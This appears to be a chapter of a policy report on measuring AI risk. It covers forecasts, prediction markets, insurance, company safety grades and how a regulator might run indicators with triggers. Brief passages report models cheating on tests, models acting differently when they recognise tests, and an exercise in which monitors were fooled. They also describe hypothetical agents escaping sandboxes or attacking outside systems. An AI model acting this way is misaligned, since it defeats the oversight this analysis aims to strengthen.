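A forecast can cover events that haven't happened yet, such as a catastrophe caused by AI, while test scores, incident counts and computing records describe things that have already happened. Forecasters can also combine very different evidence, such as a test result and a lawsuit, into one probability, and update it within minutes of hearing news.

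Forecasts are weak indicators when nobody can check them in time. In June 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 25% chance that a global catastrophe, if one happened, would come from a failure of AI. They have also given a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after the arrival of general AI. Metaculus rewards accuracy with points, but a user who says 1% can't lose points for being wrong, because nobody would be alive to score the forecast.

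### When Metaculus expects general AI

Anyone can join Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts into a median that gives recent ones more weight. Two of its questions are about when "weakly general" and "general" AI will arrive. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a conversation test, do well on two written tests and learn an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. The question on general AI adds harder tasks, including assembling a model car and holding a two-hour conversation with judges who try to expose it as a machine.

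The table shows how the median dates changed. The 2025 figures come from saved copies of two Metaculus questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
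| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

From August 2025 to July 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, although METR's longest measured time horizon rose from about three hours to at least 16 hours. By October, the forecast date had moved earlier by almost a year. Until July, someone who used the date as a measure of danger would have concluded that the danger was receding.

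The question's resolution criteria may explain part of this. A company has little reason to make its best model play *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the question can stay open while AI becomes much more capable. One trader in a similar market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, bet on "no" because of that game and the requirement for a single system.

The Decoder once reported a median forecast of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast made in early 2020. That date passed without a qualifying system, which doesn't prove the forecasters wrong, because a median gives only even odds that the system will arrive by then. In October 2026, Metaculus users still put a quarter of the probability on dates before 23 September 2026. Some had probably left old forecasts unchanged or thought that an existing system qualified.

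Manipulating the median Metaculus forecast takes no money, but it would take many accounts, because one extreme forecast hardly affects the median. It would be easier for an AI company to end the question altogether, because Metaculus accepts a credible statement by a system's developers as proof that the system qualifies. If people dispute the claim, the question's author, Anthony Aguirre (2020), and two experts vote on it.

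### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, repeatedly surveys a panel of experts that it chooses. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that general AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. "Superforecasters", people with an excellent record on other questions, said 2047.

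The experts' date is about 20 years later than Metaculus', largely because the institute uses a much stricter definition, which requires AI to beat the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Wording can shift forecasts even more. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

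A company can't join the panel to change its median, though panellists may work for AI companies or own their shares. A bigger concern is that experts have underestimated AI's progress on tests. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI score on a set of competition mathematics problems a year later. The median forecast was about 13%, and the best score was about 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the institute, AI experts put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and superforecasters put it at 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

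Moving every expert forecast earlier to correct for this could be a mistake, because people can also overestimate how useful AI is in practice. Sarma and colleagues cite an early-2025 experiment in which experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

A median can also hide disagreement. When the institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, a quarter said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less. A regulator should see that spread as well as the median.

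Panels are slow and expensive, and AI forecasters may eventually offer a cheaper substitute. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* shows that by May 2026 they were approaching the accuracy of the Metaculus community but were still far behind professional forecasters. Using them to forecast AI risk would mean relying on models built by the companies under scrutiny.

### Prediction markets and manipulation

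In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens. A price of 29 cents suggests that traders think the chance is about 29%. Reading prices as probabilities works best for events that will be decided soon. If traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a guaranteed payment of $1 in ten years is worth 61 cents today, so a market that pays no interest could show 61% for an event that everyone considered certain.

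Long-range markets also attract few traders. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus question and uses play money. A saved page shows only about two dozen traders and an expected date of 2036. Sarma and colleagues warn that people with a stake in AI could distort such thin markets to influence public opinion.

Researchers have tested how well markets resist manipulation. In 2000, the economists Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf made random trades in a small American election market, and prices returned to normal within hours. In a laboratory experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006), some traders had a reason to push the price up, but the others allowed for this and the market stayed about as accurate.

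In a larger experiment with less reassuring results, *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly moved prices in 817 markets and could still detect the effect 60 days later. The effect partly faded, and markets with more traders or an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate. Markets on AI catastrophe tend to have few traders and no outside source of probabilities.

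The risk of losing money doesn't always stop a determined trader either. In the last two weeks of the 2012 American presidential election, one trader on the exchange Intrade placed about a third of all the money bet there on Mitt Romney, and lost roughly $4 million. Romney's price stayed higher on Intrade than on rival exchanges. The trader's motive is unknown, but $4 million would be a small advertising budget for a frontier AI developer. Large bets can also be sincere. In 2024 a French trader raised suspicions of manipulation by betting tens of millions of dollars on Donald Trump, and won.

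### Insurance terms

An insurer that charges too little for a risk loses money, so its prices should reflect careful thought. But a premium also covers the insurer's costs, profit and a margin for uncertainty, so it isn't a direct estimate of probability. If a company pays $100,000 for $10 million of cover, the premium is 1% of the cover, though the chance of a full claim may be much lower.

Insurance exclusions can also be informative. Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors. An exclusion may mean that insurers think the risk is high, that they can't estimate it, or that they fear thousands of claims at once from one faulty model.

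No public body regularly publishes these terms, so there is no current figure to compare with the others. A regulator could collect the price of a standard policy each quarter. The policy would have to be the same for every company, or a developer could lower its premium by buying less cover. Even then, the price would reflect little of the risk of the worst disasters, because an insurer pays no more than the policy's limit.

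### When a warning changes the outcome

Suppose forecasters give a 40% chance that an AI agent will attack an outside company in the next quarter. In response, a regulator orders better sandboxes, and no attack happens. The forecast may have been excellent, but it now looks like a false alarm.

The millennium bug left the same uncertainty. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting date errors in software before 2000, and little went wrong. The repairs must have prevented some failures, but countries that spent much less also had few problems, so people still disagree about how much of the work was necessary.

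Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies making the boldest predictions about AI are often those investing the most in it, so the predictions and the investment seem to confirm each other.

One remedy is to ask for two forecasts, such as a 40% chance of an attack without the order and a 10% chance with it. Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional questions because they show officials what difference a decision would make. Nobody can score the forecast for the option officials reject, but near misses offer some evidence. If agents keep trying to leave the new sandboxes and fail, the original warning was probably justified.

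Using a market price to trigger regulatory action makes the problem worse. If a regulator promises to act when the price reaches 30%, traders who expect the action to succeed have no reason to push the price that high. The price can then stay below 30%, in which case the regulator doesn't act. To avoid this, traders would have to bet on what would happen if the regulator did nothing.

### The Doomsday Clock and the terror alert

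The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe, since 1947. Martyl Langsdorf, the artist who drew it, chose seven minutes to midnight because it looked good. A board of experts now sets the time every January, considering AI along with nuclear weapons, climate change and biological threats.

The Doomsday Clock gets worldwide coverage, and almost anyone can repeat the result. But no formula connects the time to a probability. The clock didn't move during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which was over in 13 days. The experts who set it began counting in seconds in 2020, and in January 2026 they chose 85 seconds to midnight, which leaves little room to show that things have become much worse.

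From March 2002 the American government published a terror alert level in one of five colours, from green for low risk to red for severe. For nine years the level was always yellow or orange, except for flights from Britain in August 2006, when it was red. The government gave Americans little explanation of what had changed or what they should do. An official review in 2009 found that the public had become indifferent to the system or distrusted it.

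Officials had reason to keep the level up, because they would take the blame for an attack on a green day but not for a year at yellow without one. The sociologist Robb Willer (2004) found that President Bush's approval rating tended to rise after terror warnings, which gave people grounds to suspect political motives. In 2011 the government replaced the colours with alerts that describe a particular threat and expire on a set date.

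### Grades for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies twice a year. In July, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Seven outside experts read evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and whistleblower protection. Each grades the areas they know about, and the overall grade is the unweighted average of the six area grades.

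Each expert decides how much weight to give the indicators within an area, and the individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't recalculate the result. The average also lets strength in one area compensate for weakness in another. No company got more than a D+ on plans for controlling extremely capable AI, and six of the nine failed.

SaferAI, a nonprofit, publishes the weights it uses in its safety ratings. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas. The table shows four of the scores recalculated with other defensible weights. "Safeguards" stands for the area they call risk treatment, and "governance" covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

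| Weighting | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All areas equal | 34.3% | 33.3% | 21.3% | 20.5% |
| Governance counts half | 32.1% | 33.0% | 22.1% | 21.7% |
| Safeguards count double | 35.6% | 34.2% | 21.0% | 21.8% |

Halving the weight of governance puts OpenAI first, and doubling the weight of safeguards puts Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. The choice of evidence matters even more. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

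### Better grades from better documents

Stelling and colleagues score companies' safety frameworks without checking whether the companies follow them. A company can therefore raise its score by rewriting its framework without changing how it tests its models, while a careful company that writes little down would get a low score. They calculate that a company would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, if it adopted the best commitment any rival had made on each criterion. They point out that xAI had promised to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report.

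The Future of Life Institute's index is harder to raise this way because it also includes results on safety tests and press reports of harm. But the institute can't verify companies' own claims. The index also considers whether a company answered the institute's survey and endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against building superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe. A company could do both without making its products safer.

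The law could make empty promises more expensive. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though this also gives companies a reason to promise less. Outside auditors could directly check what companies do. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire such auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

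Another approach is to rate behaviour. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that runs 17 tests on AI models, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. On one test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Yet Google's newer Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the content they read, so any overall ranking would again depend on how much weight each test is given. A company can't change these results by rewriting a policy, though a model that recognises the tests might change them by behaving differently.

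### Why a crude grade may still be worth having

A simple grade can bring attention to the evidence behind it. The institute's July report runs to more than 120 pages, and few people would read its evidence tables, but the grades were easy to report. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) put one in its headline, and Fortune (2025) had reported the previous edition's Ds and Fs for existential safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) listed the grades but led with the report's finding that companies had weakened their commitments.

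A letter grade can also mislead. Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, took Anthropic's C+ to mean that it was "the safest AI company in the world". The index compares company practices and doesn't measure how dangerous each company's models are. The grade also didn't reflect the finding Axios highlighted, that Anthropic had weakened its pledge to pause development. The institute criticised Anthropic for this, but Anthropic's grade was C+ both before and after.

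### Grades

Indicators in the table are graded on how well they show AI risk, with three exceptions. Company ratings are graded on how well they show a company's precautions, the terror alert on how well it shows the risk of terrorism, and the Doomsday Clock on how well it shows the risk of global catastrophe.

| Measure | Salience | Timeliness | Resistance to gaming | Validity | Power to show change |
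|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus date for general AI | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Fair | Good | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Busy real-money market on a near-term event | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Small market on a distant event | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Price of a standard AI insurance policy | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor |
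| Doomsday Clock | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Colour-coded terror alert | Good | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Future of Life Institute's index | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| SaferAI's framework scores | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |

The forecasts would be more useful if they covered questions that have clear answers within months, such as "Will an AI agent break into an outside company's systems before 31 March?" Forecasters would then build up a record that others can check. An expert panel could answer the same question every quarter, and a company would find the panel much harder to influence than a small market.

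## Running a set of indicators

An agency that publishes AI indicators will eventually have bad news to report about a powerful company or the government that pays its staff. Statistical offices have faced this problem for decades, and an AI agency can copy many of their rules.

### Start from a decision

Before choosing any indicators, a regulator should write down which decision they are for, who will make it and how often. A regulator deciding whether to inspect a frontier developer needs figures for each company. A legislature deciding whether to widen a reporting law can use industry totals. It may vote on the subject only once a year, so it gains little from monthly figures.

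The regulator should then choose a few measures with different weaknesses. Five counts based on company reports would all fall if companies searched their logs less often. A longer list also produces more false alarms. If each indicator has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a quarter, and the errors are unrelated, a set of five will produce at least one in 23% of quarters and a set of 20 in 64%.

### Definitions and a release calendar

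The next step is to set what each indicator covers and when it will be published. The United States has strict release rules for 36 economic statistics, according to Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)*. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics traces the rules to 1971, when the Nixon administration drew wide criticism for how it described unemployment figures as they came out.

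Most of the current rules are in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation* (1985). Each agency must publish the date and time of every release for the coming year. Monthly and quarterly figures should come out within 22 working days of the end of the period they cover. An agency therefore can't hold back a bad figure until after an election without people noticing.

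Agencies must also announce a change of method at least three reports ahead. For a quarterly count of AI incidents, that would mean about nine months' notice, during which companies might release several new models. An AI agency would do better to start using a new definition immediately and publish counts under both the old and new definitions for those nine months.

The first figures for a period usually change as late reports arrive, so agencies have to label each figure as preliminary or revised. If revisions are large compared with the usual change from one period to the next, the agency must improve its first estimates or publish later. If revisions keep going in the same direction, it must correct its first estimates for that bias. First counts of AI incidents would probably be too low, because some incidents come to light months later.

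The 1985 rules also barred government officials, apart from the agency's own experts, from commenting on a figure for an hour after its release. The Office of Management and Budget's *Update of Statistical Policy Directive No. 3* (2024) cut the delay to 30 minutes, on the grounds that people now discuss new figures online within seconds. None of the 12 public comments on the proposal supported it, and some warned that people would suspect political interference. The office found no sign that a shorter delay would cause confusion, but admitted that public understanding is hard to measure. An AI agency couldn't stop companies from commenting, but it could ensure they see the figures no earlier than anyone else.

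### Who collects the figures

A body that gains nothing from the result should collect the data. Events at the Bureau of Labor Statistics since August 2025 show how hard such a body is to protect.

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added just over 70,000 jobs in July, and it cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. Hours later President Trump fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed that she had faked the numbers, according to CBS News' *Trump nominates government economist to lead Bureau of Labor Statistics*. He offered no evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Fires Labor Statistics Head, Prompting Concerns About Data* (2025) reports that economists who had served under both parties defended her. The bureau routinely revises its estimates as more survey answers come in, so McEntarfer lost her job over figures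 that an honest agency has to publish.

The figures still seem reliable. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reports no evidence of manipulation, and since the dismissal the bureau has announced job losses in some months and a jump in inflation. On 7 August 2026 it published its largest downward revisions since those that preceded the dismissal. Hours later the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a bureau economist, as commissioner. Matsumoto says he is the only political appointee there and that any change of method will need approval from career staff. Those staff are probably the main reason the figures have stayed reliable, though outsiders can't tell whether the dismissal has made any of them more cautious.

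The bureau had less protection against losing funding and staff. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, and it had shrunk the sample for its consumer price index because it lacked resources. During a 43-day government shutdown it couldn't run its household survey, so it never published an unemployment rate for October 2025, the first such gap in its history. A government that disliked an AI indicator could likewise end it by withholding money and staff, without altering its numbers.

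Early access is another weak point, because the rules let the president see figures before their release. On the evening of 8 January 2026, Trump posted a graph that included job figures due the next morning, according to CBS News' *Trump posted some U.S. jobs data before its official release on Friday*. An official told Fortune (2026) that the White House was reviewing its procedures. The American Prospect quotes an anonymous former employee saying the bureau's acting head threatened to end the White House's early access. If that account is right, the bureau had some leverage over the president.

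An AI agency would need a budget fixed for several years, career staff in charge of methods, and a head whom politicians can dismiss only for misconduct. It should also publish anonymised records so that outsiders can recalculate each figure, even if the other protections fail.

### Triggers, audits and replacements

Each trigger needs a specific action and a deadline, such as a duty to inspect within 30 days once incidents reach 28. A promise to "take appropriate action" doesn't commit anyone to a particular step.

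The agency's work needs auditing, as do the companies' reports. Under the American directive, every agency evaluates each of its indicators every three years, checking the size of revisions, missed release dates and leaks, and the Office of Management and Budget reviews the evaluation. Three years is too long for AI, since the benchmark FrontierMath Tier 4 became saturated in 14 months. A yearly evaluation would be safer.

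Auditors should test companies' monitoring software too. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an exercise in which a researcher played an AI model and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The result suggests auditors should check whether a company monitors its models' written reasoning as well as their actions.

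The agency should decide in advance when to start building a replacement for a test, for example when the best model solves half of it. It can then run the old and new tests on the same models for several quarters. When it changes the definition of an incident, it can likewise count incidents under both definitions for several quarters. If it counts 20 a quarter under the old definition and 30 under the new one, it can multiply earlier counts by 1.5 to extend the new series back roughly. This assumes that the extra kinds of incident were always half as common as the original kinds, which becomes less likely the further back the series goes.

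### Who does parts of this now

Several organisations already publish some of what such a set would need.

| Organisation | What it publishes | How often | What it has access to |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests of what models can do | A first trends report in December 2025, with posts on particular models and trends in between | Leading models, some before release |
| *International AI Safety Report* | A summary of the research | Yearly | Mostly published evidence |
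| METR | Time horizons, model evaluations and reviews of companies' risk assessments | Irregularly | Models and internal data, when companies agree |
| Epoch AI | A capability index and estimates of data-centre power | As new models and data appear | Released models and public records |
| Concordia AI | Risk measures for models from 15 developers | Quarterly reports, starting with the third quarter of 2025 | Released models |
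| OECD | A database of AI incidents and hazards | Continuously | News stories |

The UK's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models by the time of its first trends report. Until then it had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents the report as a way to cut through hype and misinformation. The institute sells no AI models, but it belongs to a government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain. In May 2026 the institute also announced a partnership with Microsoft on testing high-risk capabilities. An outside body should be able to repeat the institute's results because of these ties, although the ties don't make the results wrong.

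The *International AI Safety Report* spreads political control more widely. Bengio and colleagues write that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content, they add. The report comes out yearly, which is too slow to trigger action, but its writers could evaluate other bodies' indicators.

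Concordia AI's project comes closest to a regular statistical series. The company's launch post, *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, argues that developers' self-assessments follow no common standard and that occasional outside tests can't show change over time. The company's platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

No organisation in the table can make a company hand over its logs, and none has a duty to act on what it finds. Governments could fill those gaps, but few have. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements in several areas. Only six countries (25%) had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, while 16 had them for identifying and monitoring signs of risk. Many governments therefore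 monitor AI risks without a dependable way to learn about incidents from the companies involved.

The assessment relies on public documents up to 31 August 2026, so it may miss arrangements that governments don't publicise. EU laws count towards the results for France, Germany and Italy, so one law can improve all three. The report suggests that countries build on the common format for incident reports that the OECD published in 2025. An agency could then add up reports from different countries without first translating between definitions.

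### An illustrative set of five

Suppose a state regulator has to decide every quarter whether to inspect frontier developers and whether to restrict their AI agents' internet access. The set of indicators below is an example with invented values.

| Indicator | Publisher and frequency | Trigger | Audit | Likely gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control incidents and near misses | State office, quarterly | At 28, inspection within 30 days; if still 28 after correcting for better detection, limits on internet access | Auditors search a random sample of logs | Companies search their logs less often |
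| Full success in a simulated attack on a defended network | Public testing institute, quarterly | At 3 of 10 attempts, the developer must show that its sandboxes would hold | A second institute repeats some tests | A developer supplies a weaker version of its model |
| Share of computing power used for automated research, with the amount | State office, quarterly | At 40%, evaluators check how staff supervise the work | Auditors compare reports with computing records | Companies label agents' experiments as their staff's |
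| Share of incidents that outsiders found first | University group, quarterly | At 25%, an audit of companies' monitoring | The group publishes its evidence | A company rushes to report a case once outsiders ask about it |
| Experts' estimate of the chance that an agent breaks into an outside company next quarter | Forecasting nonprofit, quarterly | None | The nonprofit scores past forecasts | Panellists with ties to a company shade their answers |

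The indicators deliberately have different weaknesses. A company that searched its logs less would lower the incident count but raise the share of incidents that outsiders found first, and the attack test results wouldn't change. The forecast has no trigger because promising a response to it would distort the experts' answers.

California could collect some of these indicators through reports it already requires. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and developers could send the computing figures with them.

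### When incident reports double

Suppose incidents have averaged 20 a quarter and the new figure is 40. In the same quarter, the developers installed better monitoring software.

| Indicator | Last quarter | This quarter | Trigger reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents and near misses | 20 | 40 | Yes |
| Simulated attack, best model | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | No |
| Computing power used for automated research | 22% | 25% | No |
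| Incidents that outsiders found first | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | No |
| Experts' estimate of a break-in | 15% | 20% | No trigger |

The count has passed 28, so the regulator must inspect. Before it restricts anything, it should find out how much of the increase is real. It should first check that the count still covers the same companies under the same definition, and that one software flaw didn't produce a dozen of the new reports.

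Next, auditors should run the old monitoring software on the new quarter's logs. Suppose the count is 25, up 25% from 20 last quarter. If the underlying average were still 20, a count of 25 or more would happen by chance in about 16% of quarters. The count is also below 28, so the regulator shouldn't restrict internet access on this evidence. The auditors could confirm the result by running the new software on last quarter's logs. If that raises last quarter's count from 20 to 32, the rise from 32 to 40 is again 25%.

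An estimate of the true number of incidents is less certain. Suppose companies disclose 80% of the incidents they detect, and detection has improved from 25% to 40%. The true number would then have risen from 100 to 125. But if the 40% comes from an audit that found 20 incidents, of which the monitors had caught only eight, the real detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%, and this quarter's total anywhere from about 80 to about 230. Running the same software on both quarters gives a better idea of the trend, though not of the total.

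The regulator should also compare the number of incidents with how much agents are used. If agents ran for 10 million hours last quarter and 15 million this quarter, incidents fell from 10 to 8.3 per million hours. Safeguards may have improved, though the total number of incidents still matters more to anyone whose systems an agent might attack.

The severity of the incidents could still change the decision. If the number of times agents broke into outside systems rose from two to six in a quarter, the regulator should consider restrictions even though the corrected total is below the trigger. With an average of two per quarter, six or more break-ins would happen by chance in only about 2% of quarters. If the number stayed at two, the regulator has no extra reason to act. Better monitoring inside AI companies affects the count of break-ins less than the rest of the total, because victims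 often notice break-ins themselves.

Finally, outsiders were the first to find a smaller share of incidents, as we would expect if companies got better at finding them. The share could also fall if the university group's funding was cut and it searched less, so the regulator should check that the group searched as hard as before.

The agency could then announce 40 incidents, up from 32 under the same monitoring, and label the 32 as a revised figure. Auditors should always do the comparison themselves, because any company with a rising count has an incentive to claim that its detection has improved.

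### Should triggers be automatic?

The main argument for automatic triggers is that they bind officials before anyone knows which company will be affected. Without them, a regulator looking at 40 incidents has to decide whether to act while under pressure from the company, its investors and perhaps a governor. Companies benefit too, since they can plan for a rule they know about.

American banking law has used such triggers since 1991. As a bank's capital falls past fixed levels, regulators must take increasingly strict steps, and they must normally close the bank soon after it reaches the lowest level. Congress introduced the rule after regulators let failing savings banks stay open in the 1980s, which made the eventual losses larger. In the 2008 financial crisis, many banks were already beyond rescue when they reached the triggers, because reported capital falls only after a bank admits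 its losses.

Triggers also invite gaming. A bank close to a threshold has a reason to delay admitting a loss, and a company near 28 incidents would have a similar reason to put off an investigation until the next quarter. Using several smaller thresholds instead of one large one would weaken this incentive. For example, if auditors checked more logs with every five additional incidents, a company would gain little by reporting 27 instead of 28.

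A trigger may also target the wrong risk as AI changes. A regulator that sets one for agents escaping from sandboxes may find two years later that the main danger comes from agents that companies have deliberately given internet access. Ziosi and colleagues find that rapid technical change has left frontier AI risk management without a stable scientific consensus, so even a carefully chosen threshold could soon look arbitrary. The rule could then require officials to act on harmless changes but not on dangerous ones.

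Requiring two indicators to agree reduces false alarms but makes the system slower to detect real danger. If two independent indicators each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given quarter, both will give one in the same quarter only 0.25% of the time. But if each has an 80% chance of catching a real doubling, both will catch it only 64% of the time. Requiring agreement is therefore reasonable before imposing a burdensome restriction, but not before ordering an inspection.

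Automatic triggers are therefore easiest to justify for first steps that impose little burden and can be reversed, such as an inspection or a demand for logs. For a more burdensome restriction, the law could require a named official to decide within 30 days and publish the reasons. Officials could still dismiss every alarm, but they would have to do so publicly and under their own names. The law could also make each trigger expire after two years unless the regulator renews it, which would remove outdated ones. Companies could lobby against renewal, so the old trigger should stay in force until the regulator replaces it or explains why it is no longer needed.
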